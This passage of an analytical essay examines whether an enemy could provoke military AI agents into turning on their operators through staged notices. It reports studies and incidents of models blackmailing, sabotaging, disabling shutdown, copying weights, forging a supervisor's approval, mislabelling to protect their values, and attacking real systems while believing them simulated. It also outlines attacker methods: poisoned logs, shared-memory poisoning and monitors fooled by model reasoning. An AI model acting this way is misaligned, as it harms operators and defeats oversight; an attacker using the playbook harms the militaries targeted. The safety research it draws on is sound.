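An attacker who knows about the traps can warn an agent or train it to spot them, but suspicion turned out to be expensive. With a warning in its system prompt, the agent fell for only about 1% of planted items, but it also rejected about 94% of the harmless ones, which left it useless for attacking anything. A majority vote among several detectors struck a better balance, falling for about 14% of planted items and rejecting a quarter of the harmless ones. Even then the risk grows as the agent reads on. If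 each planted item is a separate chance to fool it, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.142)^10 ≈ 0.78

The chances may not be fully independent, since an agent that detects one false log may also detect the next. But false logs take almost no effort to make, and a defender can vary them.

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect the weakness to last, because an agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to act on imperfect information, any of which could be a trap. An agent built for ECHOTRIBBLE would face the same difficulty on enemy machines.

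### Precedents from human wars

Armed forces have long sent false messages to people on the other side. Operation Corona, a British operation of the Second World War, closely resembles prompt injection. German night fighters relied on ground controllers, who directed them by radio towards Allied bombers. The Royal Air Force had fluent German speakers impersonate those controllers and send the fighters away from the bombers or order them to land at once. Austin's *Operation Corona* dates the first use of this tactic to the raid on Kassel on the night of 22 October 1943 and explains that many of the speakers were German Jews who had fled to Britain.

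Operation Corona depended on false orders that seemed to come from the German controllers. According to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, listeners at Kingsdown noted the frequency when the controllers came on the air, and transmitters at Rugby and Leafield then sent the false orders strongly enough to pass as theirs. SMU's *Operation Corona*, a university page, reports that the competing real and false controllers caused so much confusion that the Luftwaffe switched to women's voices. That is good evidence of disruption, though it doesn't show how many bombers the operation saved.

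The pilots remained loyal throughout, and either obeyed or tried to work out whom to obey. The British could choose the order that suited that night's raid. They could also listen to the Luftwaffe's radio traffic, whereas someone who stages a notice for an agent inside a closed headquarters network may never learn whether the agent read it.

A precedent closer to provocation comes from the Vietnam War, when the United States tried to make North Vietnam turn on its own people. From 1964, a secret military unit called the Studies and Observations Group (SOG) ran covert operations against the North. Psywarrior's *Black Propaganda* describes the "poison pen" letters that SOG drafted in Saigon and posted to North Vietnam from Hong Kong and places as distant as New Caledonia. The letters contained invented evidence that North Vietnamese officials were spies or disloyal.

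SOG also invented a resistance movement, the Patriotic League. Its agents left the League's leaflets beside roads, and aircraft dropped supplies to units that did not exist. A declassified American military study in The Black Vault's archive of government documents lists phantom resistance movements among SOG's planned methods and records that Washington had not approved creating a real one. According to Psywarrior, the North Vietnamese grew more confused the harder they hunted the League, and for a while even suspected the Soviet Union of sponsoring it.

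In 1967 SOG extended this approach in a diversionary programme called Forae, which tried to make North Vietnam distrust its own people. By then SOG had little to lose in the North, where its efforts to run real agents were almost completely unsuccessful, according to Staheli (2020) in *Analysis of Military Assistance Command Vietnam, Studies and Observation Group (MACVSOG)*. Forae had little time to work, because SOG's agent and propaganda operations against the North ended in late 1968. Staheli credits the propaganda with some effect but concludes that SOG as a whole failed to make Hanoi divert support from the war in the South.

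SOG's methods and Forae come closest to making an enemy attack its own side, but they worked through the enemy's loyalty. A North Vietnamese security officer who arrested an innocent official because of a forged letter would have been trying to protect the state. Ordinary deception of an AI agent could have the same result. An agent that guards a military network might read forged evidence that an enemy had taken over a colonel's account, and lock the colonel out during an operation.

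The framed official is a better match for a provoked agent. Someone who learns that his own government suspects him of treason has a reason to flee or change sides, even if he had been loyal. SOG's letters might have had this effect on some of their victims, but it would have been a by-product, since the operation mainly targeted the people who hunted traitors.

### What a staged notice could still add

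Provocation has an advantage over injection because a command in a supplier's document looks out of place. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added injected commands to their planted items, success rates generally fell, often because the model recognised an attempt at manipulation and refused. The commands helped in a few cases, such as persuading an agent that a machine had no weaknesses. News of a reorganisation is less likely than a command to arouse suspicion, but the same is true of a false test report. The result therefore favours false circumstances over commands, but gives no reason to choose provocative circumstances over other false ones.

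Attackers can also make commands look less suspicious by hiding them in routine records. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack in which an agent carried out instructions from a security log that it trusted. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the log had recorded an attacker's blocked request word for word.

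A stronger reason to prefer provocation is that the harm seems to come from the victim's own system. If a false report that a bridge is down sends lorries the long way round, someone will eventually find the bridge standing and ask where the report came from. If an agent leaks a file to save its programme, its records may show a decision to leak, and its owners may blame the model or the company that built it. They might then withdraw every copy. To an opponent trying to slow an army, that loss of trust could be worth more than the file. Ryan and Singer describe deception that works by increasing an enemy's uncertainty, and making an army unsure which of its agents might betray it would be a good example.

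A provoked agent may also help to hide the attack, because it knows it is acting against its owners and so has a reason to conceal what it did. However, one of the coding agents that Saebo and colleagues tested openly stated that it was breaking its limit. A deceived agent will usually explain openly that it acted on a certain report, which its staff can then check.

Provocation might also produce acts that a loyal agent would refuse under any false belief it was likely to accept. If an agent has firm orders never to send files outside the army, falsely believing that a bridge is down won't make it send them. An ordinary deceiver would have to persuade it that the recipient was inside the army or that the rule had changed. That could be difficult with a well-guarded agent, and giving it a motive to break the rule might work where a false excuse fails. But the opponent would then depend on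 an agent that is loyal enough for the army to trust it with the files, yet would leak them after reading that it will be replaced or its mission changed.

Ordinary deception doesn't give an attacker complete control either. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that attacks meant to deceive an adversary's AI tools could cause unintended escalation. A forged warning meant to delay a convoy might lead an agent to recommend a strike instead. The risk is at least as great with provocation, where the attacker doesn't choose the response at all.

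An opponent who mainly wants to destroy trust may not need a disloyal agent either. SOG didn't have to turn the officials named in its letters, because it only needed their colleagues to suspect them. An opponent could similarly forge evidence that an army's agents had been working against it, and the published stress tests would make the forgery easier to believe. The army might then switch off agents that had done nothing wrong.

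## The view that the reaction is a laboratory artefact and is being trained away

An enemy can exploit the reaction only if it occurs outside the laboratory, which some sceptics doubt. They argue that researchers produced it by removing every harmless option and stressing the importance of the model's goal, and that newer models no longer react this way even under those conditions. If the sceptics are right, most agents that read a staged notice would carry on with their work.

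### A scenario with no way out

An account by Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the 2025 stress tests, fits the critics' view. In posts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch describes going through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone. The team kept adding details, such as a chief executive who could not be reached, and Lynch wrote that each one helped to funnel models towards seeing harm as their only option.

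The effort involved would not deter a state, especially since Lynch's finished prompts worked unchanged on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Removing the innocent options would be harder, because an agent at a headquarters usually has a superior who answers messages, and a forged document can't stop it from writing to that person.

Critics also objected to the system prompt. Wyatt Walls ran a test suggesting that the self-preservation came from a single line in the prompt. That line hinted that the model should consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without the line. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who called the research "deeply, offensively unserious work", thought the line did seem to matter.

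Nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenarios to look more like real use and to give the model less legitimate cause to worry about its replacement. According to thezvi, Nostalgebraist expected the misbehaviour to largely go away. Claude Opus 4 still misbehaved "very often" to preserve itself, which Nostalgebraist found more alarming than Anthropic's own results. The scenarios were written quickly, but Nostalgebraist had hoped to show that the effect was an artefact and reported the opposite.

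### What happened when Google DeepMind removed the pressure

Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 gives the critics better evidence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers traced earlier cases of blackmail and covert resistance to shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the user's original goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme (secretly work against its overseers) or commit sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The researchers noted that businesses almost never write prompts this way.

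DeepMind's later work suggests the same. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, May 2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Making the simulations more realistic and nudging the models less tended to bring the rate close to zero. According to DeepMind's post about the work, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the rate rose to as much as 8% when the AI model that simulated the surroundings was also used to draw out bad behaviour. The post attributes much of the sabotage to role-play, since Gemini models that recognised a scenario as fiction tended to play the part of the misaligned AI.

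The DeepMind researchers also set Gemini models to work on real code from the company's alignment research, where a model with bad intentions could have weakened the software that monitors models like itself. No Gemini model schemed without special prompting. The researchers then tried ten prompts that encouraged the models to be goal-directed or to think about their own situation. Two of these led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

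This is good evidence that Gemini models rarely turn on their operators unprompted, but weaker evidence that an opponent could not provoke them into it. For example, in one Gram scenario Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended Gemini's replacement, and it committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. The rate fell to 0.2% when an investigating agent removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Removing a description of the model as a powerful AI in a sandboxed environment reduced sabotage further.

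DeepMind's post presents such findings as a way to distinguish genuine misalignment from behaviour caused by a prompt. An attacker would have little reason to care about that distinction. One sentence made sabotage about thirty times as common, and an attacker could write a similar one. At a rate of 6.2% per run, ten independent runs would have about a 47% chance of producing at least one act of sabotage.

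A reader asked the DeepMind team how much of their result came from particular trigger phrases. One of the researchers replied that being too sensitive to such phrases is effectively a misalignment problem in a model, because people won't manage to avoid them all. An enemy trying to provoke the model would search for these phrases.

### Whether a military prompt would put the pressure back

The March finding is reassuring for businesses because of how they write prompts, but armed forces may write them differently. Officers learn to state a mission's purpose and to keep pursuing it when circumstances change, so a system prompt based on such an order could easily reproduce the language that DeepMind removed. This is a guess, since armed forces don't generally publish their agents' instructions. An opponent who couldn't edit the system prompt might also use the staged notice to add some pressure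 by exaggerating what would be lost if a programme closed, though the agent should give that less weight than its operator's own words.

Armed forces could also use the prompt to make an agent less likely to react harmfully. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter argues that many warnings about military AI are overblown because they rely on tests that don't resemble responsible use. Several studies had found that unmodified language models escalate unpredictably in national security scenarios, often to nuclear war. In a counter-study, telling the model to be cautious or to consider de-escalation significantly reduced the escalation. Such instructions may not work as well against disloyalty, which is a different fault.

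### Why Claude blackmailed people

Sceptics also argue that developers have found the cause of the behaviour and are removing it. CSIS warns that the researchers who run these tests cannot fully explain why the behaviour emerges or confidently prevent it. But Anthropic now has an explanation and a remedy, at least for Claude, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes both in detail.

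Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or training for other skills might have spilled over into it. The safety training might also have had a gap, which would have left the model to fall back on pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety examples Anthropic used to train Claude 4 were conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act as an agent. They think Claude took the blackmail prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It most likely picked up that expectation from science fiction.

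Two experiments support this explanation. In a test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. The researchers also trained a newly pretrained model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Misalignment fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail or anything else in the tests. The other two explanations fit the evidence less well, because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

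The experiment with names should worry armed forces because a military agent may well have its own code name and role. An army that renames its copy of Claude could be moving it away from the character that Anthropic trained to behave well.

### Teaching reasons instead of refusals

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios much like the test. It used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model rejected the unethical option. Its average misalignment rate on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

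They reduced the rate much more by changing how the model explained itself in the examples. While generating the responses, they added an instruction to the system prompt, such as one telling the model to be open, object loudly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans, and they deleted it before training. The model in the new examples still did nothing wrong, but it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3%.

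The most efficient training set looked very different from the tests. In it, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks the model for advice. The model is under no threat and only has to reply. It gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Three million tokens of this advice did as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times the size.

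| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution more closely, and the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped this step.

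Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the constitution directly, through documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In an experiment on a small model, the gains from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Training on ordinary safety conversations also became more effective when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, even though the tools were useless for the task.

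After the advice training, a model facing the blackmail test considered using the affair but rejected the idea. It reasoned that the company had properly approved the shutdown and that new leaders were entitled to new priorities. An agent that reasons this way can avoid doing harm even if it believes a staged notice.

### A low score can hide the fault

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios similar to a test can lower the score without fixing the problem. When they trained a model on such scenarios, misalignment fell on the test but not in a broader automated audit. Anthropic had used similar scenarios to train the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the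 newer methods. An army comparing the blackmail scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would have seen almost no difference.

Sonnet 4.5 may also have done well partly because it recognised the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of that recognition. Anthropic had the same worry about Haiku 4.5 and withheld the model's full results on such tests, according to a passage from its system card (the report that accompanies a release) quoted in Willison (2025).

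### What developers report now

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, though Kutasov and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee safety in other situations. Developers' more recent reports contain less about replacement specifically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, has no separate section on blackmail or replacement. In a broad automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

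Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety controls or launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. It did so to finish the user's task, not for any goal of its own. This gives the sceptics some support, since none of it looks like self-preservation. But a false change of mission might still provoke an agent that bends rules to finish its task. Incidents during cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low.

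OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is similarly mixed. According to Transformer, an AI news site, the system card contains extensive results suggesting that the model is better aligned than its predecessors. In the same card, OpenAI says it would probably fail to catch the model if it secretly underperformed on purpose. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its newer Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts but said little about how it changed the model's behaviour.

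Outside tests suggest that progress has been uneven. The threats in Zhang and colleagues' tests made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour, as one would expect if Anthropic's training works. But they had a large effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's near-zero rates. Part of the gap may exist because Zhang and colleagues also counted milder misconduct. Their tests may also have included triggers that DeepMind's own tests missed.

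### Triggers that the old tests did not contain

Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers for new failures. In one scenario, a model working at a fictional AI laboratory learned that its team would go ahead with an experiment the model had objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the older tests, interfered in 8 of 20 but told the team each time. Both models were reacting to a decision about the work, which is closer to a changed mission, and nobody had threatened to replace them.

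A simpler experiment isolated the effect of one sentence about how a model's labels would affect future training. The model had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, because the other model had refused, on ethical grounds, to do things such as help with mass surveillance. When a truthful label would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 3.3%. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

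The news in this experiment came in the judge's own instructions, which an outsider would struggle to alter. A stricter definition of compliance also helped a good deal. With it, Mythos Preview mislabelled only 6.7% of transcripts and mostly declined to give a label, which Anthropic permits. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that news that threatens something recent Claude models value can still change their behaviour. An opponent might provoke an army's agents more effectively with a false report that the army was about to misuse them than with one about their replacement.

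Leaks were much rarer. Lynch and colleagues tested 13 models in a scenario where a laboratory appeared to be misreporting a safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential material outside without permission in 3 of 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did.

Some of the Gemini runs came closer to a staged notice. In a cybersecurity job, Gemini 3.1 Pro read that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy, then made unauthorised changes and forged its supervisor's approval. In another scenario, its operator told it to shut down, and it backed up its memory files first. These are single transcripts, and the researchers searched for failures by adjusting scenarios to particular models, so the results don't show how the models rank or how often an ordinary agent would misbehave. They do show what a determined search can find, and an attacker would search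 in the same way.

News that another agent faces shutdown can provoke a model into harmful acts. Kahn describes experiments at two Californian universities in which seven models had to assess a second model or manage its files, and learned from documents that doing the job faithfully would get the second model shut down. The prompts did not stress the importance of the task, so the March finding can't explain the models' behaviour. All seven protected the other model to some degree, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part.

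Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when it had information about another model, in 31% of trials on average compared with 1% otherwise. An army that runs its agents in teams would give an opponent more relationships between agents to exploit. A false notice that one agent was about to be shut down might lead another to inflate the first agent's scores, which could keep a poor planning tool in service.

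The training that worked on Claude may have a weak point. In the run where the model accepted its shutdown, it relied on signs of proper process, such as approval by the company's two top executives. An opponent could forge a notice that lacked those signs, making the decision seem to come from an officer acting without authority. An agent that has learned to respect legitimate decisions might then resist. Nobody appears to have tested this on a military agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment found only in particular contexts may be harder to detect, and more harmful, than the company expects.

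## Whether a planted notice would reach the agent and be believed

In the stress tests, the agent was certain to read the news of its replacement or changed mission, because the researchers had written the emails in its inbox. An enemy would first have to get a document into an army's systems, and the agent would then have to believe it.

### Four ways in

The easiest way to get a planted notice to an agent is to put it in public material, because an agent that collects open sources for an intelligence staff reads whatever its opponents publish. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, describes how an adversary can lay traps in material that a model is likely to retrieve. But a foreign website is not a credible source for news about which software an American headquarters will retire next month.

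An agent would be more likely to believe a false message if it came over the army's own channels. Freestone compares the threat to an enemy introducing false commands into a radio network. Agents can fail to verify who is writing to them. In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, one agent accepted a stranger as its owner in a new chat channel, judging by the display name and tone, but another social engineering attempt in the trial failed. On a military network, an attacker would probably have to take over an account or a communications link before trying anything similar.

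A compromised supplier or ally gives the attacker both access and credibility, but the attacker has to break into that organisation first. For example, it would be normal for a contractor on a radar programme to write to the army about the programme's future, and the army's agents would have good reason to read the message.

The fourth route is shared memory, the notes that a group of agents all use. Once one agent saves a piece of news there, the others may read it as something their own side knows, with no trace of who first sent it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that one poisoned record can affect many agents and that replacing the model doesn't remove the record. Removing it requires rebuilding the memory from records whose origin is known.

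Closed networks block most notices planted in public sources, and signed orders make it much harder to forge a general's command. Both are less effective against planted news. Rumours, meeting minutes and suppliers' complaints about cancelled contracts are unsigned, and an agent may draw conclusions about its future from any of them.

A closed network also takes in material from more open ones. Matsuoka illustrates the danger with invented numbers for two groups of agents, one networked and one more isolated. Each compromised agent in the networked group compromises an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group before anyone removes it. Each isolated agent compromises 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the networked one. Within either group alone the problem would die out, since each agent compromises fewer than one other. Together, the groups keep reinfecting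 each other, and the number of compromised agents eventually grows by about 9% per round. When a and d are the averages within the groups (both below one) and b and c the averages between them, the spread sustains itself if:

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

In the example, that is 0.22 compared with about 0.14. Matsuoka was writing about malicious content, but false news could spread the same way, perhaps more easily, because agents summarise news for one another as part of their work. It could also stop spreading sooner if a summary reached an officer who knew the programme was safe.

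Agents that gather intelligence or attack networks, as ECHOTRIBBLE's would, can't be closed off from enemy material, because their work depends on reading it. That material will never carry the army's signature, so an agent that ignored everything unsigned couldn't do its job.

### What has to coincide

Matsuoka calls the paper's scenario "Order 66", after the command in the *Star Wars* films that makes a clone army turn on its generals. The command works only because someone altered the soldiers beforehand. In the AI version, an attacker plants a dormant rule in a model, an add-on or a shared memory, and the agents behave normally for months until an ordinary-looking email or document triggers it. The damage depends on what authority the agents already have, such as permission to delete files. Large-scale harm also requires the army's attempts at containment and recovery to fail.

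Researchers have demonstrated each of these parts separately, and some have occurred in real incidents. But Matsuoka, reviewing evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no publicly documented case of the whole chain. Matsuoka also warns that proving each part works doesn't prove the chain works, since a part's chance of success may change when it depends on the others. The same warning applies to provocation, because the evidence for delivery, belief and harm comes from different experiments on different models.

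Provocation would require planting one fewer item, because the staged notice would be the trigger and the model's own tendencies would take the place of the dormant rule. But Matsuoka notes that a trigger may do nothing in a system without the hidden condition. A staged notice could fail the same way with a well-trained model, and the attacker might never find out why.

### What an agent can check

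An agent can compare a notice with other documents in its context, checking the sender's name, the date, the style and whether the news fits what it already knows. If it has the right tools, it can also search for confirmation or write to a superior. All of these checks give it more text, some of which the same attacker may have written. The agent can't see how a document got into its context unless the surrounding software labels documents reliably.

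Freestone argues that ordinary language makes this worse, since it is ambiguous and depends heavily on things left unsaid. Freestone cites vague orders in the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, and lists habits armies adopted to prevent such mistakes, including standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders and reading messages back. Even with these habits, orders still rely heavily on shared training. For example, an order need not tell troops to avoid casualties, because everyone already knows to do so.

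An agent has less background knowledge than the officers in its office. If both read that the agent's programme is "under review", an officer might know that this happens every spring, while the agent might conclude that it will soon be replaced. An attacker can therefore leave a notice vague and let the agent infer the threat. The vagueness also makes the result harder to predict, since another agent might read the same words as routine.

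Freestone's further claim, that agents have none of the natural defences against deception that people have, is too strong for current models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven current models respond to requests to stop work. They took recordings of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request and let the model continue. In one set of runs, the request was plain text that the model could not check. In another, they hid a supposed order from a human overseer inside a file or query result that the agent had to read for its task, and the right response was to carry on working.

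| Model | Failed to stop when genuinely asked | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most of the models that were hardest to fool also ignored real requests, although the comparison is rough because the genuine requests came in six wordings and the planted ones in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both rejecting planted requests and accepting genuine ones. When Biyani and colleagues added a way to verify signatures, most models ignored far fewer genuine requests.

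These requests were commands, and an agent can obey a command without forming any view about its own future. But an agent that stopped had taken a line in a data file to be its overseer's word, which is close to what a staged notice requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the easiest to fool, and the threats in Zhang and colleagues' office scenarios also increased its misconduct more than any other model's. This is worrying because an attacker would look for a model with both weaknesses.

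Even when a signature check was available, agents that kept working on command-line tasks most often said they did so because the request looked suspicious. Few of these agents used the check, and most of the cases came from Qwen.

An agent that doubts a notice may resist because of those doubts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model in situations where it learned that it would be replaced. The model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4. When it did, it tended to justify this by citing security concerns or doubts that the replacement was legitimate. A staged notice that looked slightly wrong might therefore fail to convince an agent that headquarters wanted to replace it, yet still lead the agent to obstruct whoever seemed to be trying to replace it.

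### When the agent thinks it is in a test

An agent may also conclude that its whole situation is staged. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, spoken or not, that it may be in a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed it far more often than earlier models. In the UK institute's scenarios, it remarked without prompting that it was being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of its test cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's own automated audits, the model refused or voiced suspicion because it thought it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts.

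When the UK institute directly asked Sonnet 4.5 to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model already had this ability near the start of the later stages of training, and that training made it consider the possibility of a test more readily.

Besides the blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition in 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. They did this by damping patterns of internal activity linked to fiction, fakery and testing. Normally the model said it was being tested in more than 80% of these scenarios and misbehaved in none. With some of the patterns suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8–9%. Suppressing ten random patterns caused no misbehaviour, so the effect was not simply due to disturbing the model. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed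 at zero throughout. Suspicion of a test therefore accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour but not all of it. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% that Claude Sonnet 4 reached without interference.

More recent models more often voice the suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than earlier models and that its internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. If an attacker's notice was melodramatic and resembled a published stress test, it might make an agent behave especially well. A dull notice in a genuine inbox might arouse no suspicion, and the army's own test results would then overstate how safe the agent was.

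All this assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In cybersecurity work, that suspicion can make it more dangerous, because it may break into a real company that it takes for a harmless simulation.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

The closest real evidence on false belief comes from incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during tests. OpenAI's disclosure of similar incidents prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July. A fourth came to light in August. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

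Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model lost contact with its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into an unrelated system nearby. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then attacked a third party.

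In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to an understandable mistake, because it had told the models that there was no internet. After a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. It concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had seen, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly described only about 1% of them that way and had treated most of the others as part of the simulation. The model could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so in the middle of a task that depended on the system being simulated.

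The investigators replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. These signs changed what the model said more than what it did. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act against outside systems about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It reliably gave up its original route only when a line in the results stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing instead.

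Mythos 5's behaviour shows that it would be hard to tell from an agent's words whether it had believed a staged notice. An agent may write that it doubts a notice and act on it anyway, or accept the news and carry on as before.

The simulation idea doesn't explain every case. When investigators paused the record and asked Opus 4.7 about its target, 89% of the time it answered that the target was real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had permission to attack. More proof that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, but a banner forbidding access cut the rate at which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation, and mostly assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise.

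These cases are less useful to an attacker than they might seem. The false statement was an accident, and it concerned the setting, not the agent's replacement. It also came from the operator, in the instructions the model had most reason to trust. A staged notice would usually arrive in the middle of a task, from a less trusted source, as one more piece of evidence, and the models in these incidents explained such evidence away.

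In another of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. If staged notices lose influence in the same way, one that an agent reads in the morning may have little effect by the afternoon. A notice in long-term memory would have a more lasting effect, because the agent might reload it at the start of every session, before committing to a course of action.

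An opponent might do better to persuade the agent that a real operation is an exercise. Armed forces run exercises all the time, and an agent that believed the lie might be careless with real systems. This would be ordinary deception, not provocation. Military agents could be especially prone to the mistake if they learn their work in simulators. Anthropic suspects that its own models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one.

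Newer models seem less prone to this. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do on a real network. A model can also do harm on the internet without being mistaken about whether it has access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

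An agent's false belief can also mislead the people or software watching it. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When investigators removed that reasoning, leaving only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

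## Whether current agents do harm once they believe the notice

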